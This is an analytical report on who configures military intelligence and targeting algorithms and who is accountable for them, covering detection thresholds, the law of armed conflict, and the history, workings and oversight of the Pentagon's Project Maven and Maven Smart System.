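# Who configures military intelligence algorithms, and who holds them to account

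## What it means to configure an intelligence algorithm

Military intelligence algorithms are programs that armed forces use to turn satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and written reports into lists of things and people to watch or attack. Most are decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. Such systems date from the 1970s, when they ran on decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how machine learning has since taken over much of that work, so developers now train programs on large volumes of data instead of writing their rules. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) discusses recent uses in Gaza, in Russia's war against Ukraine and in the US campaign against Iran.

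Configuring an intelligence algorithm means making the choices that determine what it does in use: the data it receives, the categories it sorts things into, the score at which a result counts as a finding, the model it runs, the screen its users see, and the rules on who may use it and for what. No one person makes all these choices, and armed forces publish few of them.

### From sensor to target nomination

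Suppose a satellite photographs a long eight-wheeled vehicle under netting on a forest road. The vehicle may be a missile launcher or a mobile crane. Several groups of people are involved in what happens next. The division of work differs between countries and programmes, but it usually follows roughly this pattern.

A commander states what the force needs to know, such as where the enemy keeps its launchers, and intelligence staff turn that into tasks for satellites, aircraft and drones. Their choice of where and how often to look affects every later stage, because a district that nobody photographs yields no detections, while one under constant watch yields many, including false ones.

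The model that examines the photograph learned from older pictures in which people had drawn boxes around vehicles and named what was in each box. A government programme office, the staff who run a military purchase, usually writes the list of names and the instructions, and a contractor's workers label the pictures. If the list contains "missile launcher" and "lorry" but nothing for cranes, each worker has to decide what to do with cranes, and the model will reproduce those decisions. Labelling people is more difficult, because someone can eventually inspect a launcher to confirm what it is, whereas "member of an armed group" is an intelligence service's judgement. A model trained on such labels repeats the service's earlier judgements, including its mistakes. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe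 target lists of this kind, on which a person may appear because their daily movements and habits resemble those of people already under suspicion.

The model supplier handles training. Its engineers decide which pictures to hold back for testing and how heavily to penalise a missed launcher compared with a false detection. In *Losing public law values*, a Miller Center excerpt from her 2025 book, the American law professor Ashley Deeks argues that engineers embed values in an algorithm at this stage, through its initial weights and the outcomes they prioritise, even if they have no training in law or policy. The priorities matter far more than the initial weights, which are often random numbers. The programme office decides which tests the model must pass. The size of a training set doesn't show how varied it is. Wood and colleagues mention a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm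 was trained on more than 800,000 frames, but a buyer would still want to know how many of those show snow, netting or cranes.

In use, the model gives the vehicle on the forest road a score for "missile launcher", say 0.71 out of 1. If the score is above the threshold, the system reports a detection. The supplier normally delivers the model with a default threshold. The programme office or the integrator (the company that joins data feeds, models and screens from many suppliers into one working system) may change it. Some systems leave the setting to the analyst.

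The integrator's software then combines the detection with other material, such as a radar pass from the same night, a radio signal or an informant's report. MetaConstellation, a product of the US software company Palantir, takes in data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking transponders and social media. Wood and colleagues report that, according to the company, it also sends an alert whenever the data match a rule a user has written. An analyst who asks for an alert on every launcher within two kilometres of a radio transmitter is therefore configuring the system too. Someone must also decide how close in time and place two reports must be to count as reports of the same vehicle, and whether one source may confirm another. Two reports from a single informant ought to count once, which is possible only if somebody recorded where each came from.

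The integrator also makes most of the decisions about what appears on the screen. The analyst may see the figure 0.71 or only a red symbol, and the crane may or may not appear as an alternative. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a system that ranks possible targets influences which of them the user looks at. Such design can also contribute to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

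The analyst now looks at the picture and confirms or rejects the detection. A senior officer decides how many pictures the analyst must review in an hour and what counts as confirmation, and these decisions can affect the result as much as any setting in the software. If the analyst confirms the detection, the staff propose the vehicle for attack, a step called target nomination. A military lawyer reviews the nomination, and a commander with the necessary authority approves or refuses it. The force's own rules determine which attacks need a lawyer's opinion and how senior the commander must be.

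The commander decides about one vehicle using the results of decisions other people made about vehicles in general, possibly years earlier. Blanchard and Bruun likewise say that these systems can require people to make targeting decisions, including decisions about general types of target, as early as design and development.

### Choosing a threshold

The threshold is the easiest of these choices to put into numbers. Take an invented district with 10,000 objects, of which 100 are missile launchers and 9,900 are something else. The same model, at two different thresholds, gives these results:

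| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of launchers reported | 90% | 70% |
| Share of other objects wrongly reported | 1% | 0.1% |
| Launchers reported | 90 | 70 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 30 |
| False detections | 99 | about 10 |
| Share of all detections that are launchers | 48% | 88% |

At the lower threshold, more than half of the detections are wrong. The model makes a mistake on only one in a hundred of the other objects, but there are so many of them that these mistakes outnumber the correct detections. Overall accuracy would hide this problem, because the lower threshold sorts 98.9% of the objects correctly. A program that never reported anything would score 99%.

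The higher threshold removes about 89 false detections but leaves 20 more launchers unreported. Let *M* be the harm from one missed launcher and *F* the harm from one false detection. The total harm is then 10*M* + 99*F* at the lower threshold and 30*M* + 9.9*F* at the higher one. The lower threshold is better only if 20*M* is greater than 89.1*F*, that is, if a missed launcher is about four and a half times as bad as a false detection. An officer defending a city against missiles may well think that it is, while an officer responsible for a region full of civilian lorries may not. The model cannot settle this, so anyone who picks a threshold is deciding, perhaps without noticing, how to weigh missed targets against mistaken strikes.

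A false detection leads to a mistaken strike only if it gets through the later steps, so the size of *F* depends on what happens after detection. If analysts throw out nine in ten false detections, about 10 of the 99 remain at the lower threshold and one remains at the higher. If they work in a hurry and catch only half, about 50 remain at the lower threshold. The lower threshold may well cause that hurry, because it gives them 189 detections to check instead of 80. One officer can lower the threshold because analysts check everything, while another cuts the time for checking because the software is good, and together their decisions produce an error rate that neither of them chose.

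The share of correct detections also depends on where the force uses the model. If the force moves it, at its lower threshold, to a district with only 10 launchers among 10,000 objects, the model will detect 9 launchers and mistake about 100 other objects for launchers. Only about one detection in twelve will then be correct, even though the software hasn't changed. This assumes that the 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate hold in the new district. Those rates come from tests, and Human Rights Watch warns that tests and simulations give only a partial picture of how a system performs or fails, and that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another.

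### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun compare such weapons with decision-support systems across four phases of targeting: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the mission phase, while decision-support systems can be used in every phase, although their use in setting goals is still more of an aspiration. An autonomous weapon that classifies a crane as a launcher will attack the crane unless something prevents it, but the same error in a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

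The difference between decision support and an autonomous weapon can be small in practice. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command can determine which kind of system a piece of equipment is. Even if the code stays the same, an analyst who approves every item on the screen, at a few seconds each, has arguably turned decision support into something close to an autonomous weapon.

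Most of the rules and draft rules nevertheless concern autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapon systems, and the main international forum, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has spent more than ten years on the same subject. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) finds the same imbalance in the legal and policy debate. One reason is that a machine that kills on its own is a vivid example. Another is probably that arms control has generally dealt with objects. Negotiators can define a weapon by a feature and ban or restrict whatever has it, but decision support is a changing combination of data feeds, models and screens, and Human Rights Watch argues that it is a mistake to treat AI as a single weapon. Governments can also argue that decision-support systems leave the decision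 to a person, who is already bound by existing law.

The treaty work is unfinished even for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the parties to the convention agreed to spend two years elaborating an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding one (ICRC, 2026). The agreed work does not cover software that recommends targets to a person. On military AI in general, states have adopted political declarations and summit documents, which Human Rights Watch considers too abstract; it wants a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards exist. Blanchard and Bruun are more cautious and think the similarities and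 differences between the technologies could justify adding decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, opening a separate process for it, or giving it no special treatment.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

Decision support has no special rules, but whoever plans or decides on an attack owes the same basic legal duties with or without software. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify a target and choosing means of attack that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains the fullest written version of these duties.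 The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but both accept the core of these duties as customary law.

These legal rules are hard to translate into settings. The law sets no permitted rate of false detections, so neither column of the table above is lawful or unlawful in itself. Proportionality requires a judgement in each case, which lawyers assess against what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available. When that information comes from a screen, the people who designed the screen have influenced what it was reasonable to conclude. Precautions must be feasible, and what is feasible depends on circumstances, including time. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses an AI system which shortens the time for checking cannot then use lack of time as a defence. This is an advocacy organisation's reading, but the opposite reading would let a force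 weaken its own duties by buying faster software.

Article 36 of the protocol also obliges its parties to examine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) hold that this duty arguably binds other states as well. They see three difficulties when the weapon, means or method is software. Companies may have built it for civilian purposes unlike its military use. Models can change after an armed force has begun to use them, so one review beforehand is not enough. Users also find new purposes for a system. Project Maven, the US programme that grew into the Maven Smart System, started as a tool for analysing video and later acquired targeting functions. Lowering a threshold could raise the same problem on a small scale. In the invented district, it multiplies the false detections by ten, yet an armed force might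 well treat it as routine maintenance. Assaad and Dorsey accept that a target-generating system could in principle pass an Article 36 review and still contribute to unlawful attacks, because of the speed and volume at which staff use it.

### Accountability and the double black box

Accountability is an actor's duty to explain a choice to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Assessing accountability for any configuration choice means establishing who made the choice, who could see it, who could change it, and who answered for it.

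The answers may well be four different people. Suppose that the vehicle on the forest road was a crane after all, and that a strike killed its driver. An engineer at the model supplier had set the threshold at 0.6, an official in the programme office could have found that number in a test report, and only the integrator's staff could change it. Investigators, however, will most likely begin with the commander who approved the strike, and who may never have heard of the number. In law this is the right place to begin because, as Assaad and Dorsey stress, a commander remains responsible whatever technology the force uses. But that responsibility is for the strike, and does not make anyone answer for the threshold.

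Deeks has given the best-known account of why such gaps are hard to close. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she describes two black boxes, one inside the other. The outer one is the secrecy of national security decisions, which already keeps legislators, judges and the public from learning what the executive has done. The inner one is AI, because the users of many systems, and often the programmers, cannot tell how the system arrived at a given output. Outsiders therefore have trouble finding out what officials decided, and the officials have trouble explaining it even to themselves. In her book, Deeks calls the result "double unaccountability", because secrecy hides which office made an error, and the long chain of developers, trainers and users makes it unclear who is to blame for an algorithm's part in it. Contractors lengthen the chain. The US Freedom of Information Act does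 not apply to them, and the public generally does not know what is in their contracts. Deeks cites the carmaker Volvo as one of the few companies that have accepted responsibility in advance for accidents involving their self-driving cars.

The argument is strong, but it groups together obstacles that need different remedies. Nobody can yet tell from inspecting a large neural network why it gave the crane a score of 0.71. But the threshold of 0.6, the list of categories, the alert rules and the number of pictures an analyst must clear in an hour are all easy to understand. Only commercial or military secrecy, or poor record-keeping, prevents an outside reviewer from examining these choices. Human Rights Watch similarly distinguishes technical opacity from institutional opacity (classification and trade secrets) and procedural opacity (missing documentation, too little time or training). Much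 of configuration is opaque only in the institutional and procedural senses, and an inspector with a security clearance could examine it without understanding neural networks.

Deeks looks to bodies that can do the examining in the public's place, which she calls surrogates. The traditional ones are Congress, the courts, lawyers inside the executive branch, inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of US government departments) and whistleblowers. In *Secrecy Surrogates* she adds technology companies, US states and localities, and foreign allies, arguing that the executive needs their expertise or cooperation and so cannot keep everything from them. She is cautious about all of them. In a March 2026 lecture, reported in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), she said that Congress depends on the executive for its information, and that courts must wait for a case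 and then tend to defer. In the same lecture she doubted that international agreements would help much, because compliance is so hard to enforce, and put more hope in domestic procedure. She proposes a statute, modelled on the US law on covert action, that would require the president to approve high-risk uses of national security AI. She also suggests regular reports to Congress and a joint committee on AI with permanent staff.

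Faiza Patel, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice in New York, doubts whether parts of this would work. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) objects that reports on covert action concern separate events, while a system that supports command on the battlefield may run day and night. Congress would first have to decide which of the system's outputs or errors were worth a report, and it might lack the staff to understand them. The objection has less force against reports on configuration, because a change of threshold or of permitted use is a separate event, with a date and, in a well-run programme, a name attached. Patel also thinks the companies are unlikely guardians, because they press governments to adopt AI and warn against regulation. Deeks concedes that a supplier might misstate how reliable its system is or refuse to hand over its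 data. According to Deeks in 2025, only the US executive had imposed substantive rules on its own use of national security AI.

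## Project Maven: from labelled drone video to a system used across the US military

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, lists this among the problems Project Maven was meant to solve. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel working at the Pentagon, wanted software to make the first pass through the footage. A colleague paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, which could put a white dot on the screen whenever one kind of object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who formally approved the project in April 2017. Cukor ran it until late 2021.

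Much of this history is public only because Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist, wrote a book about it, *Project Maven* (2026). Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that the programme has for years been exempt from reporters' Freedom of Information Act requests and that its budget is secret. According to The Cipher Brief, Manson drew on internal documents and more than two hundred insiders and opponents. Kraus raises the possibility that some of these people gave her a curated view, which is hard to rule out when so few others can see the records.

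### The first labels and the first users

The Pentagon decided which objects the models should detect. Work's founding memorandum made Cukor's team responsible for organising the labelling as well as obtaining the algorithms. In July 2017 the Defense Department said that the team was starting with 38 classes of object, chosen mainly for the fight against Islamic State.

People much further from the war did some of the labelling. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google, one of Maven's early suppliers, had used the crowd-work company Figure Eight, whose pieceworkers marked objects in images and apparently had no way of knowing what their labels would train. Workers in that position can't point out that a category in their instructions makes no sense for the place where the drones are flying.

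Work wanted algorithms in real use by the end of 2017, and the team met the deadline by deploying them in Somalia. Kraus recounts that the special operations troops there found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. In one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. More than half of the software's detections were still wrong.

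The troops in Somalia judged the software themselves and switched it off without asking the office that had chosen the categories. They could do without it because Maven only added boxes to screens they already used. Switching it off became harder as Maven replaced older systems.

### Google's withdrawal

In 2018 Google employees discovered that the company was working on Maven, and many protested. Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published AI principles, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke accepted international norms.

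Losing Google as a supplier did little harm to the programme. According to Kraus, Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Maven's staff then kept using them, with a different company doing the maintenance, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its Maven work. Microsoft and Amazon were willing to take Google's place.

Google's staff could therefore decide what their employer would do next, but they had no say over models the Pentagon already held. The Pentagon also kept control of the categories and the programme's purpose. The protest gave the public its first clear view of Maven, and for a while Google's managers had to explain themselves to their staff. The exemption from information requests followed soon after the press coverage, leaving outsiders fewer ways to find out what the other suppliers were doing.

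Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. CSIS reports that in 2026 the company agreed to provide its technology on the Pentagon's classified networks. Google had written the pledge alone, and nobody outside the company had a right to enforce it. A restriction in a contract is stronger because the customer has signed it, though Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has tested how much stronger.

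### How Maven became a targeting system

At first, military users saw Maven's detections in the software they already used to watch drone video. In 2018 Cukor began working with several organisations, including Palantir and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, on a purpose-built platform. Palantir's prototype largely won out and became the Maven Smart System (MSS), now the US military's main platform for combining sensor data and managing targets. "Maven" alone still means the wider programme, which includes the work on computer vision, the branch of AI that recognises things in images.

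The US military introduced MSS into targeting in stages. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), citing Manson's book, dates its use in targeting to at least 2019, in the operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. In 2020, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing how far MSS could directly assist with targeting. Around then, Maven started training models on satellite photographs.

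The corps used the system heavily after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By May it was frequently sending the Ukrainians packages that often contained a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location for something they might want to strike. It sent 70 of these on some days and 267 on the busiest. According to Kraus, the Americans called them "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia directly. The name of a category in a targeting system can thus imply a legal and political position. Calling the packages targets would have suggested that the corps had nominated them, whereas the chosen name made the decision to attack, and the duty to verify, appear to begin with the Ukrainian officer who received the package.

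Maven then spread quickly. MSS had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said in September 2026 that the number had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). By March, every combatant command, the US military's term for its regional and functional headquarters, was using Maven (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). NATO bought its own version in 2025.

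Its uses have also widened. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September that MSS was moving into logistics, readiness and budgeting and had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). A unit that dislikes one of Maven's models may no longer have an older system to go back to.

### How the Maven Smart System works

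To help identify the vehicle on the forest road, which may be a launcher or a crane, MSS first gathers the material about it. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to its version in 2024, by Manson's count, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources include satellite pictures, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Before MSS, an analyst might have had to carry printouts from one terminal to another. Cukor said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

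Computer-vision models search the pictures, and MSS draws a yellow box around anything they label as a potential target. A user then checks the label. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that Stanley demonstrated this step in public in March 2026, using a "left click, right click, left click" to turn the object in the box into an entry in a targeting workflow. How much thought users give to the clicks depends on who they are and how rushed they are. One officer, speaking to Manson, used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe rapidly agreeing with the algorithm.

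Once the user has accepted the vehicle as a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, choose one, order the strike and watch the result through the same sensors. Stanley said this process had previously taken eight or nine systems. A ranking by time to strike would put the fastest option first, even if a slower one carried a smaller bomb that would spare the house next door. CSIS says MSS brings information about civilian populations into the same interface, but CSIS does not list civilian harm among the criteria for comparing the options.

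Maven now also includes language models, which Palantir supplies through a product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS describes three tools, drawing on the company's unpublished documentation. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that a user uploads. Maven Agent Studio offers assistants that can use an organisation's own information. Maven Logic lets people without programming skills build, test and release functions that run on a language model.

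With Maven Logic, an intelligence sergeant could, for instance, write a function that reads each morning's reports and flags every village where two informants mention a launcher. This would be a configuration choice, like the alert rules described earlier, but the sergeant could make it in plain English, perhaps within an hour, and without the tests that a vision model normally has to pass.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections from vision models and find patterns in them over time. If many of the detections are wrong, the pattern may be wrong too, and an analyst who reads a fluent summary of it won't necessarily see the scores of the underlying detections. People can't check everything by hand either. Defense officials say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026,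 *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), which would take 12,500 people eight hours to read at a page a minute.

### Who sets which part

Responsibility for these settings is spread over several organisations:

| Part of the system | Who mainly sets it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | The Defense Department, with differences between commands; users can switch types of data on and off | Which sources a given user had on at a given moment |
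| Object categories and vision models | Cukor's team at first; from 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, with its suppliers | The score at which a yellow box appears, and who may change it |
| Map, workflow and ranking of strike options | Palantir, as integrator | The weight given to each criterion |
| Language model | Its developer, the Pentagon (which admits models to classified networks) and Palantir | Which model produced a given answer |
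| Assistants and user-built functions | Units in the field | Who tests a function before others rely on it |

The division of roles can change. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an outside company's AI system sent its detections into MSS, so a yellow box may not come from a government model. Users also alter the process. Stanley said in September that his side develops the algorithms and pushes them out, and that the "operational community then takes the process and they reconstruct it". The Marine Corps, for example, has replaced its manual procedure for filing situation reports with a Maven application.

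It is hard even to tell from outside which language model MSS uses. CSIS describes Anthropic's Claude as the model that had powered MSS to date, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". Yet in a sworn declaration from June 2026, cited by Just Security, Stanley stated that xAI's Grok had contributed to workflows in MSS during the war with Iran. These accounts may both be true, if Grok was added late or did only minor work. But tracing an error in a summary requires knowing which company's model wrote it.

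Stanley has called the platform Palantir's "software-as-a-service product", while a Marine Corps message describes it as government-owned and contractor-operated. The contract determines who may alter the software, and the Army's agreement with Palantir covers this.

### What the performance figures measure

The best-known accuracy figures for MSS are old. Just Security reports that in early testing it correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate dropped to 30% in snow. Just Security does not describe the test design, such as the number of pictures, their source or how long the analysts had. It also gives no snow figure for the analysts, who presumably do worse in snow too.

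If the 60% is the share of real tanks that the system found, it doesn't show how often the system mistook other objects for tanks. In the invented district of 10,000 objects, with 100 tanks in place of the launchers, about 86% of the system's detections would be right if it mislabelled one in a thousand of the other objects as tanks, but only 38% if it mislabelled one in a hundred. Kraus's statement that more than half of the early detections were wrong concerns a different place and task, so it can't be combined with the 60%.

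The military has analysts review the software's output, and comparing the software with analysts does not test that arrangement. A poor model and a careful analyst may do better together than either alone, since they make different mistakes. They may also do worse than the analyst alone, if the boxes draw the analyst's attention away from everything outside them. Models have improved a great deal since those tests, and CSIS writes that MSS has become dramatically better since 2024, but gives no new accuracy figure.

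A second much-quoted result comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which the 18th Airborne Corps used MSS with a targeting cell of roughly 20 people. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, this cell performed as well as the one that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history.

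That is a hundredfold reduction in people, and it would still be large if heavily discounted. But the comparison is between an exercise and a war, and sensors, communications and weapons improved in the twenty years between them, so it can't isolate what MSS contributed. CSIS presents it as a measure of productivity. It doesn't show how many of the nominated targets the cell identified correctly, and an exercise has no civilians whose deaths would reveal an error. Some of the 2,000 may also have done checks that a cell of 20 has to skip or leave to software.

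Other claims for Maven have the same limit. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS concludes that MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The figures it cites support the claim about speed, but none measures rigour or judgement.

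Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, doubts that better recognition would settle the matter. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), she argues that military claims to accuracy conflate how exactly a weapon hits the chosen point with how well the attacker knows who or what is there. However well software learns to apply the label "enemy vehicle", whoever wrote the labelling instructions still decides what makes a vehicle an enemy's.

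Suchman's argument is weak for tanks but much stronger for people and civilian vehicles, as the US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 illustrates. The strike killed ten civilians, and Maven played no part in it. One member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed AI for drone cameras. But the crew correctly saw a white car and men loading containers into it. They mistook the driver for a militant and the containers, which held water, for explosives. A model that recognised cars and containers perfectly would have identified the same objects without correcting either mistake. It might still have saved lives by detecting the children near the car, whom the crew missed, so the team member's claim has some merit. But it would not have changed the judgement that the driver was an enemy.

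### Who has answered for Maven

Maven began in the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security, the Pentagon's own intelligence staff. The line of responsibility was short, since Cukor ran the project from that office and the deputy secretary had personally approved it. Everyone in the Pentagon knew whom to ask about a category or a model, but the public could not question either official.

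In 2022 the Biden administration divided the programme. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over the geospatial work, including producing computer-vision models. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), a new body meant to spread AI through the department, paid for the MSS licences and managed the text-based functions. Some duties stayed with the intelligence staff. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, reported that the move ran late because Congress had passed a stopgap budget, which blocked money for new arrangements. The delay lasted months, although Congress had taken no view of Maven itself.

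The division reflected NGA's expertise in imagery and CDAO's in software, but it weakened accountability. If a vision model had mislabelled the crane as a launcher and the screen had failed to show the alternative, NGA would have answered for the label and CDAO for the licence under which Palantir supplied the screen. The lowest official with authority over both was the deputy secretary of defense. It was also less clear who managed the platform than the division suggests. Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office* names NGA as the agency that managed MSS, although CDAO paid for the licences.

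Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who became NGA's director on 3 June 2022 according to the Council on Foreign Relations, had doubts about Maven. Manson relates that he had asked about its records and about who would be responsible for its results. Records matter because an investigator can reconstruct a decision only if the system has stored what the user saw, which model version drew the box, what score the model gave it and who accepted it. MSS could in principle keep a better record than the printouts it replaced, because all of these steps take place in one program, but whether it does depends on what someone has configured it to log.

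Kraus writes that within a few years Whitworth was "fully sold on the project", but does not say what changed his mind. Whitworth may well have received satisfactory answers in classified briefings, but if so, the assurance rests on the judgement of one official who has since left. *Frank Whitworth III Named Satellogic President* (Smith, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the satellite company Satellogic named the now retired admiral as its president, in charge of internal operations and of its defence and intelligence products. Cukor had also left the service, and was working at the bank J.P. Morgan when Manson first met him in 2024 after almost a year of asking (*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, 2026). Military officers change posts every few years in any case, so a successor can learn why a category or threshold was chosen only from written records.

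### The Feinberg memo

On 9 March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered that administration and oversight of MSS move again, this time from NGA to a program office inside CDAO. His memo also told officials to make MSS a program of record, with formal approval and its own place in the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. The under secretary for research and engineering was to take over as authorizing official, the person who accepts the security risk of running a system on government networks. Purchases would go through an existing Army agreement with Palantir. Feinberg promised "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management".

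The promise is plausible for the platform, because one office would run it and one program director could answer for it. It is less plausible for the vision models, because the memo deals with MSS and NGA has its own Maven programme, which Palantir said in 2024 had become a program of record in 2023. Manson told DefenseScoop (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026) that, as she read the memo, nothing would change for NGA's programme in theory, and that she intended to check. If she is right, the models that label the crane and the platform that displays it still belong to different agencies, and the Army now holds the contract as well.

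The memo also made the security decision less independent. While NGA authorised the system, that decision was made outside CDAO, the office trying to spread its use. CDAO has been under the under secretary for research and engineering since 2025, so the same official would now oversee both the push for wider use and the judgement that the system is safe to run. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that a rushed transition had probably left security flaws. Feinberg's instructions gave priority to delivery, allowing research and engineering to change the timetable if any task in the transfer threatened to disrupt the supply of MSS to the forces.

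Program-of-record status would still bring some outside control. Congress would see a separate line for Maven in the budget and in the department's five-year plan, and Feinberg says in his memo that the status will ensure rigorous testing standards. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expects it to prompt the services to organise training and maintenance, which had not kept up with the number of users. She also thinks that Maven grew so fast because it had very little structure, and worries that the new status could stifle it. Units could adapt the system without asking anyone, but they also didn't have to record what they had changed, which is part of the case for the new status.

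The Pentagon has explained little of this in public. When DefenseScoop asked NGA how the 2026 transfer differed from the one in 2023, NGA referred the question to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security. Palantir also referred questions about Maven to the Pentagon.

### Whether the changes have taken effect

At least part of the management of MSS has moved. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that Colonel Molly Solsbury, an Army intelligence officer, had become MSS program director inside CDAO by early August 2026. It has not been publicly confirmed whether the authorizing official's role has also moved.

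The formal status is more doubtful. In August a Pentagon official said that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options", although the decision had supposedly been made in March. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the new status as something that Feinberg had ordered. The department was also considering a larger program office for command and control that might absorb MSS, which would change the line of responsibility again.

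Use of MSS expanded before the paperwork was finished. From 1 October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves. Previously, only certain units could use it, and only on a network for secret material. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Corps told commands to name an implementation lead. That person is responsible for the rollout, but not necessarily for the settings. Vincent's report does not mention that MSS had become a program of record, and the Pentagon did not immediately answer her questions about the expansion or the value of the contract behind it.

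## The US Army's agreement with Palantir: who owns the software and may change it

The US armed forces pay Palantir for the right to use MSS, but the company still owns the software. Feinberg's memo assigned all MSS contracts to an Army agreement that dates from July 2025 and is capped at $10 billion over ten years. The terms of such agreements partly determine whether a unit can change a Maven setting itself or has to ask or pay somebody else.

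### The lawsuit over Army intelligence software

In 2014 the Army began planning a new version of its main intelligence system, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A). The old version's data architecture was more than ten years old and nearly obsolete. The Army wanted a single contractor to develop a new one. Palantir already sold a data platform, Gotham, and argued that the Army could buy the core of the system and add other applications.

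A 1994 law requires US agencies to buy commercial products where practicable. Before asking for bids, an agency must determine whether a commercial product could meet its needs as it stands, if modified, or if the agency made reasonable changes to those needs. Two studies for the Army had favoured mixing commercial and custom software. In July 2015 the Army nevertheless concluded, with hardly any explanation, that it could not buy the new version as a commercial product. Palantir sued and won, and in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018) the Federal Circuit upheld an order that stopped the Army from awarding the contract until it had made a proper determination.

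The judges ruled that the Army had skipped a required step, not that Gotham was the better system or that the Army had to buy it. Schooner wrote in *Commercial Products and Services* that the decision appeared to make an old requirement more urgent. Palantir then competed for the work and won the first order over Raytheon, according to MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*. The award could be worth more than $800 million over ten years.

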